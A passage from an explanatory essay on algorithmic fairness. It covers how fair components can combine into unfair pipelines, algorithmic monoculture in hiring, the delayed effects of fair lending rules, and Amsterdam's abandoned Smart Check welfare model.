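Each screen passes 50 of the 100 qualified people in each group, so each satisfies equal opportunity, the fairness criterion that requires equal pass rates among qualified people. Yet a qualified member of group B is half as likely to get an interview as one of group A, because an interview requires passing both screens. In group A, the same 50 people pass both, perhaps because both screens reward the same schooling. In group B, passing one screen has nothing to do with passing the other, so only 25 people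 pass both. When each screen passes 50% of a group, the number who pass both could be anything from 0 to 50.

*Fair Pipelines* (2017) measures the second stage only on qualified people who passed the first. This measure shows the problem, because the test passes all 50 of group A's remaining applicants but only 25 of group B's 50. Gaps measured this way multiply, so if qualified members of one group are 10% more likely to pass at each stage, they are 21% more likely to get through both. If neither stage has a gap, the whole has none. Fair stages therefore do make a simple pipeline fair, as long as the engineers at each stage test it on the people who reach it. The company that sells the online test may have only its own sample to test on, but the employer has both lists of names and can find this fault without a regulator by counting who got through.

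That reasoning assumes that the second stage judges each person separately, and it fails when a person's result depends on who else passed the first stage. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally able and equally likely to be hired, but managers always put Ana with beginners and Ben with a star. Ana is promoted whenever she is hired and Ben never is, although both the hiring odds and the promotion rule look fair. Dwork and colleagues show that the unfairness in such pipelines can be arbitrarily large even with only two stages, and that simple audits can miss it. The people who design the two stages therefore have to coordinate in some way, but they don't have to settle everything at the start, because some designs for the first stage leave considerable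 freedom in the second.

### When fair rules compete

The general theory comes from Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*. They mainly use individual fairness, a standard that compares pairs of people instead of groups. For each task, such as choosing whom to show a job advert, a metric D gives the distance between any two people, from 0 if they are alike for that purpose to 1 if they are as different as possible. Let p(u) and p(v) be the chances that a rule selects persons u and v. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

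|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances. Dwork and Ilvento consider two rules that compete for one slot, as two advertisers do for one space on a web page. They prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics (at least some distances between people lie strictly between 0 and 1), there are rules that each meet this standard alone but break it when they compete. This holds however the platform settles ties.

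Two advertisers can each bid fairly and still produce an unfair result when they compete. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so the job advertiser bids for each of them with a probability of 0.5. Ana buys far more groceries than Ben, and a grocery company fairly bids for her with a probability of 0.8 and for him with 0.2. The grocery company pays more and wins whenever both bid. Ana therefore sees the job advert only if the grocery company doesn't bid, which gives her a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, against 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for Ben. Dwork and Ilvento cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker on adverts for science and technology careers, which were meant to be gender-neutral but reached people unevenly because of high demand for some groups' attention.

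Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, has the platform draw one advertiser at random for each person and then apply only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser is equally likely to be drawn, Ana and Ben each see the job advert with a probability of 0.25. The advertisers don't have to change anything or share any data. However, the platform shows fewer adverts, and Ana's chance of seeing at least one falls from 0.9 to 0.65. An engineer at the platform could make this change with a short program if the managers responsible for revenue allowed it, but an engineer at the job advertiser could not.

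The job advertiser can make things worse by trying to fix the problem alone. Dwork and Ilvento describe home-goods companies that bid heavily to advertise to new mothers. The job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women, so it bids more for all of them. It then reaches more of the women the home-goods companies don't want much, but is still outbid for new mothers. Equal shares of qualified women and men now see the job advert, which meets the group criterion, but mothers remain shut out. The advertiser may not know this, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who has children.

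Combinations can also be unfair when there is no competition. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay the tuition, five need a quarter of it covered, and three need all of it covered. The aid office is short of money, so it offers each student full funding with the same probability. Both offices have treated the students equally, but the two who can pay will attend whatever happens, while the other eight depend on luck. Only someone in charge of both offices can ask whether the university as a whole is fair to the ten, and that person would also have to decide whether ability to pay should count.

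Often nobody is in charge of all the parts. If two colleges independently admit one applicant with a probability of 0.5 and another with a probability of 0.01, the gap of 0.49 at each college may be exactly what their qualifications justify. But the chance of getting into at least one college is 0.75 for the first applicant and about 0.02 for the second, a gap of 0.73. Each college could be following the fairness standard, and only a common admissions body or a legislature could address the combined gap.

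These theorems prove only that some fair rules clash. Dwork and Ilvento think that clashes between competing rules are common in practice, but they also prove some reassuring results. Adding a college keeps the whole system fair if everyone has at least a 50% chance of getting into one or more of the existing colleges and at least a 50% chance of getting into the new one. With enough applications, any gap between people's chances of at least one acceptance shrinks. The theory also assumes the metric is already known, although deciding who counts as alike for a job is the main obstacle to using individual fairness.

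A failed fairness test on the whole system can mislead too. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of success on each of two attempts. In the other group, half the people have a chance of 1 and half have 0.5. Both groups average 0.75 on a single attempt, but the average chances of succeeding at least once in two attempts are 0.9375 and 0.875. The groups now differ, even though the gap between any two people's chances has shrunk or stayed at zero. Dwork and Ilvento regard that failure as a technicality. They also show that parts that look unfair in isolation can combine into a fair whole, so an audit of a single part can't establish whether the whole is fair or unfair.

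### Rawls in pieces

Philosophers have found a related problem in John Rawls's theory of justice. Under his difference principle, inequalities must work to "the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as *A Response* (2024), a law review article on Rawls, quotes from *Political Liberalism*. Some computer scientists apply the principle by training programs to choose the option whose worst-off person does best. In 2024 Franke pointed out that the principle lacks what he calls an aggregation property, so every system in a society can satisfy it even if the society as a whole does not.

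Suppose that one system distributes housing support and another distributes training places, and that the benefits can be counted in the same units.

| | Person X | Person Y |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, unequal option | 1 | 5 |
| System 1, equal option | 2 | 2 |
| System 2, unequal option | 5 | 1 |
| System 2, equal option | 2 | 2 |
| Total if both choose equal | 4 | 4 |
| Total if both choose unequal | 6 | 6 |

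Each system chooses the equal option because its lowest share is 2, compared with 1 in the other option. X and Y end up with 4 each when they could both have had 6. The designers followed the principle correctly but left everyone worse off, including the worst off.

The example depends on X doing worse under one system's unequal option and Y doing worse under the other's. If system 2's unequal option were (1, 5) instead, X would lose both times, and the two unequal options would give X a total of 2 and Y a total of 10. The cautious choice, which gives each a total of 4, would then be much better for X. If disadvantage accumulates, as writers on structural injustice maintain, a person who comes last in one system will often come last in the next. Franke's argument is therefore a good reason to reject the inference from fair systems to a fair society, but not to stop protecting the worst off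 within each system.

Rawls's idea of fairness concerns the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, courts, economy and forms of property (Prindle Institute, 2026). A single scoring program is none of these. A program that set everyone's taxes and benefits would arguably be part of the basic structure, and the principle would then apply to it directly. But employers and landlords would also affect how well off people were, so the program's designers still could not tell from its own figures who was worst off overall.

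*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, likewise argues that applying Rawls's Difference Principle locally does not ensure fairness across society. The problem predates machine learning and also arises outside Rawls's theory. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) showed that, under two leading theories of fairness, distributions that are each fair can be unfair when combined, and two unfair distributions can combine into a fair one.

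An engineer working on system 1 can't avoid the loss in the table without knowing what system 2 can offer, but a city that runs both systems could. Where different organisations run them, the job falls to whoever sets taxes and benefits, since they can see what each person ends up with. They too would find it hard to measure housing and training in the same units.

### The same answer everywhere

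The same person is more likely to come last every time when many institutions use one model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this shared use of a model algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. According to *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory showed how shared hiring algorithms could reduce welfare across the labour market, and Peng and Garg (2024) extended it to large markets.

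When employers share one model, more qualified people could be rejected everywhere, even if the model is better than the employers' separate decisions. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, independently of one another. All three reject the same qualified person in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. Now all three buy one model that wrongly rejects only 20%. Each employer makes fewer mistakes, but the share of qualified people rejected by all three rises from 2.7% to 20%, because the model rejects the same people each time.

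The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer is usually not a serious wrong, but that arbitrary exclusion from a wide range of opportunities can be.

Creel also worked on the largest measurement so far, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 mostly large employers. Between 2018 and 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a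 rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for a manager to read.

Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. The average position rejected 41.8% of applications. If ten screens with that rate decided independently, only about one applicant in 6,000 would fail them all. This comparison is rough because positions differ and people choose where to apply, but Bommasani and colleagues' own analysis also found more repeated rejection than would occur by chance. They applied the same test to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection very closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

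Part of the explanation is simple. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so a person whom such a model rejected at one company would be rejected at the next. The company also stored each applicant's results and used them again for 330 days. Somebody who played badly on a Monday morning carried the result into every application for most of a year. (Most applicants applied through pymetrics only once, so they never met this problem in the data, though they may have met it at other vendors.)

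Bommasani and colleagues could run every applicant through every model because the models always give the same answer to the same gameplay. Each applicant got at least one recommendation. But under more realistic patterns of application, people would need to submit 25 applications each for the rate of total rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

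The same data also include the opposite case, in which the whole looks fair but many of its parts do not. American regulators look into a hiring process when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Over all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But American guidelines apply the test to each job, and 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants, even though pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model it built. Those positions received over a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Testing only the overall rates would have hidden the problem.

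The effect doesn't require a shared vendor. Bone and colleagues tested ten language models from ten developers, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a finished version after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and meet people's preferences. Each model saw a vacancy and two invented career profiles and chose whom to call for interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal race, sex and age. Post-training made the models better at picking candidates whose skills and experience matched the job, but it also made their choices much more alike. The share of candidates whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the finished models, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. Age was the main cause of the range, because finished models were 3.6% less likely than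 base models to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten.

The study shows that developers can produce a monoculture without any agreement, by each improving its own product. The 17.3% isn't an estimate of how many people are locked out of work, because the profiles were artificial and no real employer polls ten models. The researchers could inspect intermediate versions of one family of models, Olmo, and found that the extra age bias came in during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from worked examples. That stage also brought the biggest improvement in choosing suitable candidates. An engineer who looked there could find the age bias and perhaps reduce it, but couldn't see that nine other companies' models were rejecting the same people.

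If there are 50 jobs for 100 people, 50 people go without, however the employers choose. Monoculture affects who those people are and makes the same people more likely to go without next time, but it doesn't create the shortage. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning monoculture based on the farming analogy. It examines the worry about exclusion, and a second worry that shared algorithms give people too little power over their prospects in some ways and too much power to game the system in others. It finds a third objection more compelling, that a single algorithm is worse than several at gathering information. Three employers who make separate mistakes learn more between them about an applicant than three who repeat one verdict, and that matters to the employers as well as to the applicant.

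One employer can hardly prevent repeated rejection, because it sees only its own applicants. A vendor like pymetrics sees the same person at many companies, so it could let people replay the games or flag anyone its models have rejected everywhere. When different vendors' systems or different language models make similar decisions, preventing repeated rejection takes someone with access to all of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask policymakers for more transparency and new ways for independent researchers to get data.

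### What a loan does to the borrower

So far the parts have been different systems at about the same time. A decision can also be fair today and do damage over the following years. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of lending in which a bank lends to people above a certain credit score. In their simulations a borrower who repays gains 75 points on the score, and one who defaults loses 150. If the chance of repayment is p, the expected change is

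75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is more than 2/3. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average.

If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects to make money only when p, the chance of repayment, is more than 4/5. A bank that maximises profit therefore lends only to people whom loans help on average, so it doesn't lower any group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the ratio of loss on default to gain on repayment is larger for the bank than for the borrower. A rule that forces the bank to lend at equal rates to two groups can make it lend to people whom loans harm on average.

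Suppose a bank lends to two groups. In the larger group of 400 people, 60% have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 40% have a 0.5 chance. In the smaller group of 100, 20 people have a 0.9 chance, 40 have a 0.5 chance and 40 have a 0.3 chance. Without constraints, the bank lends to everyone with a 0.9 chance, which is 60% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, and the smaller group's average credit score rises by 10.5 points. If the law requires equal loan rates, the bank could lend to fewer people in the larger group, but it earns more by raising the smaller group's rate to 60%. Because that group is small, the bad loans lose the bank less money than turning away good customers in the larger group would. The 20 good borrowers still gain 52.5 points each on average, but the 40 new borrowers lose 37.5 points each, so the average score of the group the rule was meant to help falls by 4.5 points.

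Liu and colleagues ran their model on credit scores for some 300,000 Americans from 2003. Equal loan rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. They did not when it lost ten times as much, because such a bank lends so cautiously that even equal rates stay in the range where loans raise the average score. Equal opportunity, which here requires equal loan rates among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case. But Liu and colleagues also found settings in which equal loan rates help and equal opportunity harms, so neither rule is always better.

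Their model also provides an argument for fairness criteria. If a bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, perhaps because its records are poor, it lends too little to that group, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. How much a criterion helps therefore depends on how bad the bank's information is, which depends on history as much as on the model.

The results come from a simplified model that covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the person refused. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuccessful application may lower a score, but they consider the effect small next to that of a default. *FairSense* (2025) gives it more weight. Someone refused by one bank may apply to several others, and every application can lower their score. A lending system can therefore have equal loan rates at launch and become unfair as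 these losses accumulate in the group that started with lower scores. A bank that lends less to protect people may harm them in another way.

If somebody knows how decisions affect people later, there is a better tool than the criteria. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit it gives up. It would then lend to people whose chance of repaying lies between 2/3 and 4/5. On average, these people gain from a loan and the bank loses money on them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a training method of this type, in which engineers choose a measure of delayed impact and the algorithm looks for an accurate model that keeps that measure within set limits. Engineers need data about what happened to earlier borrowers to do this. The bank's management also has to agree to the loans that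 lose money, or a regulator has to require them of every bank so that the generous banks don't bear the cost alone.

### Changing what a default costs

In Liu and colleagues' model, a missed payment lowers a score by 150 points, a penalty that some company chose. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, build a lending model in which this penalty can change. An applicant's chance of repaying rises by k after they pay a loan on time, falls by c times k after they pay late, and stays the same if the bank refuses them, so c measures how severe the penalty is. A loan helps on average if the chance of repaying is more than c/(1 + c), which for c = 2 is again 2/3.

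Liu and colleagues allow the bank to use a different threshold for each group, whereas Zhang and Hosoi require one threshold for everybody, as American law on disparate treatment suggests. Zhang and Hosoi prove that if the advantaged group has a larger share of its people at every level above the threshold, its average rises at least as much as the other group's, so the gap stays the same or grows. Under some conditions, the thresholds that would avoid this harm the advantaged group without helping the other.

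The two groups in the last example illustrate this. Let k be 5 percentage points, and let a lighter penalty reduce c from 2 to 0.5. The figures are the changes in each group's average chance of repaying over one round, in percentage points.

| Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.8, c = 2 for everyone | +2.10 | +0.70 | grows by 1.40 |
| Threshold 0.4, c = 2 for everyone | +1.10 | −0.30 | grows by 1.40 |
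| Threshold 0.4, c = 0.5 for everyone | +3.05 | +1.35 | grows by 1.70 |
| Threshold 0.4, c = 0.5 for the smaller group only | +1.10 | +1.35 | shrinks by 0.25 |

Moving the threshold (the first two rows) can't narrow the gap. A lighter penalty for everyone helps both groups but widens the gap. Only the targeted change narrows it, and only when combined with the lower threshold, because the penalty affects only people who get loans. Which row is best depends on how much one cares about the gap relative to the total. Zhang and Hosoi compare interventions for policymakers who weigh these differently, and for cases where changing the penalty is difficult. They find, counterintuitively, that a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality may sometimes do best to help only the under-resourced group.

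The bank's engineers control the threshold but not c, which depends on late fees, on the companies that compute credit scores, and on the laws that govern both. *FairSense* similarly divides a lending system into settings that its builders can configure, such as the threshold, and features of the environment that they can't, such as how credit scores are updated. Zhang and Hosoi still start from the premise that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for the social consequences of these systems. With their model, an engineer can calculate beforehand that no threshold will close the gap and tell the bank or the regulator which number would have to change.

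In other models, design choices help more. Hu and Chen, whose work Liu and colleagues describe, found that requiring equal selection rates in a temporary labour market can lead to lasting equality in the permanent one. Williams and Kolter, according to Zhang and Hosoi, studied a lending model much like Liu and colleagues' but with a slightly different rule for updating scores. In that model, lending without constraints can increase inequality, and fairness constraints sometimes bring the groups closer together. Cruz Cortés and colleagues simulated fairness constraints and two structural changes, a different starting distribution of scores and a boost for the disadvantaged group, and in many situations the structural changes worked better. A small change in how scores respond to a loan can thus reverse the advice. No proof can establish how real borrowers' scores respond, so researchers have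 to follow borrowers for several years to find out.

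## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model meant to help choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. The city followed nearly all the standard advice on ethical AI and then let journalists test the result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems public bodies actually use. Smart Check is therefore unusually good evidence of how far careful engineering can go, although it comes from a single city.

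### Why the city was careful

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, according to *AI Debris* (2026). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The authority falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and wrongly ordered parents to repay their benefits. The demands put families in debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

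The consulting firm Accenture built Rotterdam's welfare model, which scored people already on welfare using 315 variables, including neighbourhood, past partners and enrolment in a language course. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that struggling mothers from abroad were among the people it rated most suspicious, especially if they were young and spoke little Dutch. Experts thought the model was only marginally better than picking people at random, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

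In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) trace the suspicion of migrant mothers in such cases to decades of Dutch welfare policy rather than to the biases of individual programmers or civil servants. They argue that anyone who had read the list of variables with that history in mind could have spotted the problem before the model went into use. This is convincing for Rotterdam, where the bias was visible in the list itself. Amsterdam is a harder test of the argument because its engineers removed the suspicious variables.

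### Fifteen facts about an applicant

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. An investigation can delay badly needed payments. More than half find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first check and send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of them having real errors in their applications. It also wanted to spare people debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

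The engineers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a person, so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigation department, where one employee checked whether the flag made sense and another investigated. A third employee, in a different department, made the final decision.

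The model's weak point was its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data left out nearly everyone they had trusted. More than half of the records were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

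### The recipients' council says no

In autumn 2021, the team presented its plan to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city. Members objected to variables such as year of birth, which they considered discriminatory. They also thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and with too little transparency and democratic control. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop.

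The team removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the whole benefits system.

He may have been right, but that doesn't answer the objection. The engineers were working on how to treat groups equally when predicting errors, while the council was asking whether the city should make such predictions about poor people at all. Better variables could address the complaint about age but not the objection to making predictions. If officials resemble the public surveyed in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), they are also poor judges of how recipients will see these systems. In surveys of more than 3,200 people in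 the United States and Britain, those who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI with benefit decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

### Who fares worse under the first model?

The city chose a fairness criterion it called the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the group's size. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should carry an equal part of that burden. It rejected equal false discovery rates, which amount to equal precision, because it thought this measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

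Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
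| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The third row, the city's criterion, is the product of the first two. For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% is 13.7%, and for the others, 53.04% × 33.33% is 17.7%. On this measure, a non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong, so a Dutch person under investigation could also claim that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

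The criterion also determined how the engineers had to change the flagging rates. They would have had to flag Dutch applicants less often or non-Dutch applicants more often to equalise the second row, whereas they had to do the opposite to equalise the third.

Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which was 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. The base rates in these data were therefore 47% and 60%, far enough apart that the criteria were bound to conflict, as Chouldechova had shown for COMPAS. Meeting the city's criterion would also have left honest non-Dutch applicants at higher risk of being wrongly flagged than honest Dutch ones. If the engineers had got the false positive share to exactly 15% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37%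 of the non-Dutch ones.

### Reweighting the records

The city's analysts tried the first model on real applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators check its flags, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nationality still affected the scores even though the model left it out, because the remaining 15 features were related to it, and nobody could have learned this by reading the list of variables.

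The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the engineers reweighted the training data, making some records count more than others. Suppose the records cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom had a form worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The usual method counts each of the 40 as 1.25 records and each of the 60 as 0.83. For forms that were in order, it counts each Western applicant as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. In the weighted data, 50% of each group have a form worth investigating, so the model is less likely to treat a feature as suspicious just because it is common among non-Western applicants. These figures are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted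 the weights in the same directions. The engineers needed to know people's nationality to do this, even though the model never used it.

In internal tests, the reweighted model gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of false alarms, and it showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, a gap the city had not looked at, and reweighting made it larger.

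Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned of something like this. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Smola and Smola later proved a general version of his point. The city still had reason to correct the original bias, but it could not treat a passed bias test as proof of fairness. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city nevertheless told residents that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

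### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the live pilot from June to August 2023, though the city's pages give April as the start. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time the people it flagged faced real investigations.

The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

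The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. According to its final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance, even though Lighthouse Reports worked from results that the city had calculated. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. While running the tests, officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. Still, the reporters' version seems safer to rely on, because they published their data and code and others can check their calculations.

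In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to refine the model. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024, after the city spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

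### Why did the bias change direction?

A badly set threshold explains part of the failure. About half the cases in the model's training records were worth investigating, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose the true share among applicants was 7%. When the two kinds of case are equally common, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among the applicants the starting odds are only 7 to 93, so the same score means odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or about a 9% chance that the case is worth investigating. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The true distortion was probably smaller, since the model's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'. But Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. An engineer could have done that in an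 afternoon, so the rise in investigations is weak evidence for the systemic view.

The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting corrects for the gap between groups in the training records. If the groups who applied in the summer of 2023 were more alike than the people in those records, the correction would overshoot, and the model would flag too few people in one group and too many in the other. That would fit the direction of the change. But the original bias had appeared in real applications as well as old investigation files, so the applicants would have had to change within about two years, and nobody has shown that they did.

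Another possible explanation is that the investigators' judgements affected the result. A flag counts as a false alarm when an investigator judges it unfounded, and the city had admitted that such judgements were subjective. Women and Dutch nationals fared worse in the pilot, as they had under the caseworkers. If investigators found fault more readily with the forms of men and migrants, fewer flags on those people would count as mistakes, whether the model or a caseworker had raised them. The available figures can't confirm this, because they were calculated as if the investigators' verdicts were always correct. If this explanation is right, though, no adjustment to the model would have removed the bias, and the bias test itself was unreliable.

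Some of the reversal may also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, which is 22% more. A gap that large would turn up about one time in twelve even if the model treated the sexes identically. If it had wrongly flagged only 40 men and 49 women, a gap that large would turn up about one time in three. The city's word "inconclusive" is fair, because a few months of data were probably too little to tell bias from chance.

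The city could have settled much of this by randomly assigning half the applications to the model and half to the caseworkers. Instead, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening for all applications, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. Random checks on some of the people the model did not flag would also have revealed errors it missed.

The case does not prove that a fair model is impossible, because the city ended the experiment before it knew whether the model's faults could be fixed. Two of the likely faults, the threshold and the design of the pilot, were ordinary mistakes that better engineering would have avoided. The labels are stronger evidence for the systemic view, because engineers can reweight them but only the people who carry out investigations can make them accurate.

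### Back to the caseworkers

When the pilot ended, Amsterdam returned to the process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy because many of de Zwart's criticisms also applied to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the recipients' council, agreed that the old process discriminated, as the council had always said. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and the distrust recipients felt.

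In January 2024 the city abolished the recipients' council, citing an evaluation that found it was not working properly. The city promised a new arrangement and said it would consult organisations representing recipients in the meantime (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

Later that year, Groot Wassink wrote to the city council about how his department would prevent bias. In the letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, he concedes that the department can't prevent bias entirely, because everyone has it. He planned a pilot that would add random checks to those that staff make because something looks wrong, to find out how much bias affects the staff's checks. This is close to the comparison that the Smart Check pilot lacked, and it needs no model. When the reporters published their story in June 2025, the city had postponed a promised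 report on human bias several times and still had not delivered it.

The letter also describes changes that would make a wrongful or trivial accusation less damaging. The city planned to reduce fines, shorten repayment periods for people who ran up welfare debts by accident, and distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate abuse. National law limits these changes because it counts every failure to report required information as fraud. After the story appeared, a spokesperson added that the national system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". These changes come closest in this case to Green's idea of substantive fairness, but the data scientists who built Smart Check did not control the investigations or the penalties, and the alderman controlled them only in part.

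Bodaar has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." Amnesty International wants to go further and has called for a ban on risk profiling by governments, with an immediate halt until the ban takes effect, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*. Neither step would make the rest of the system fair. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national agency that handles unemployment benefits, had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The UWV sets fines after an investigation ends, so even a perfectly fair screening model would not have protected those people from harsher fines.

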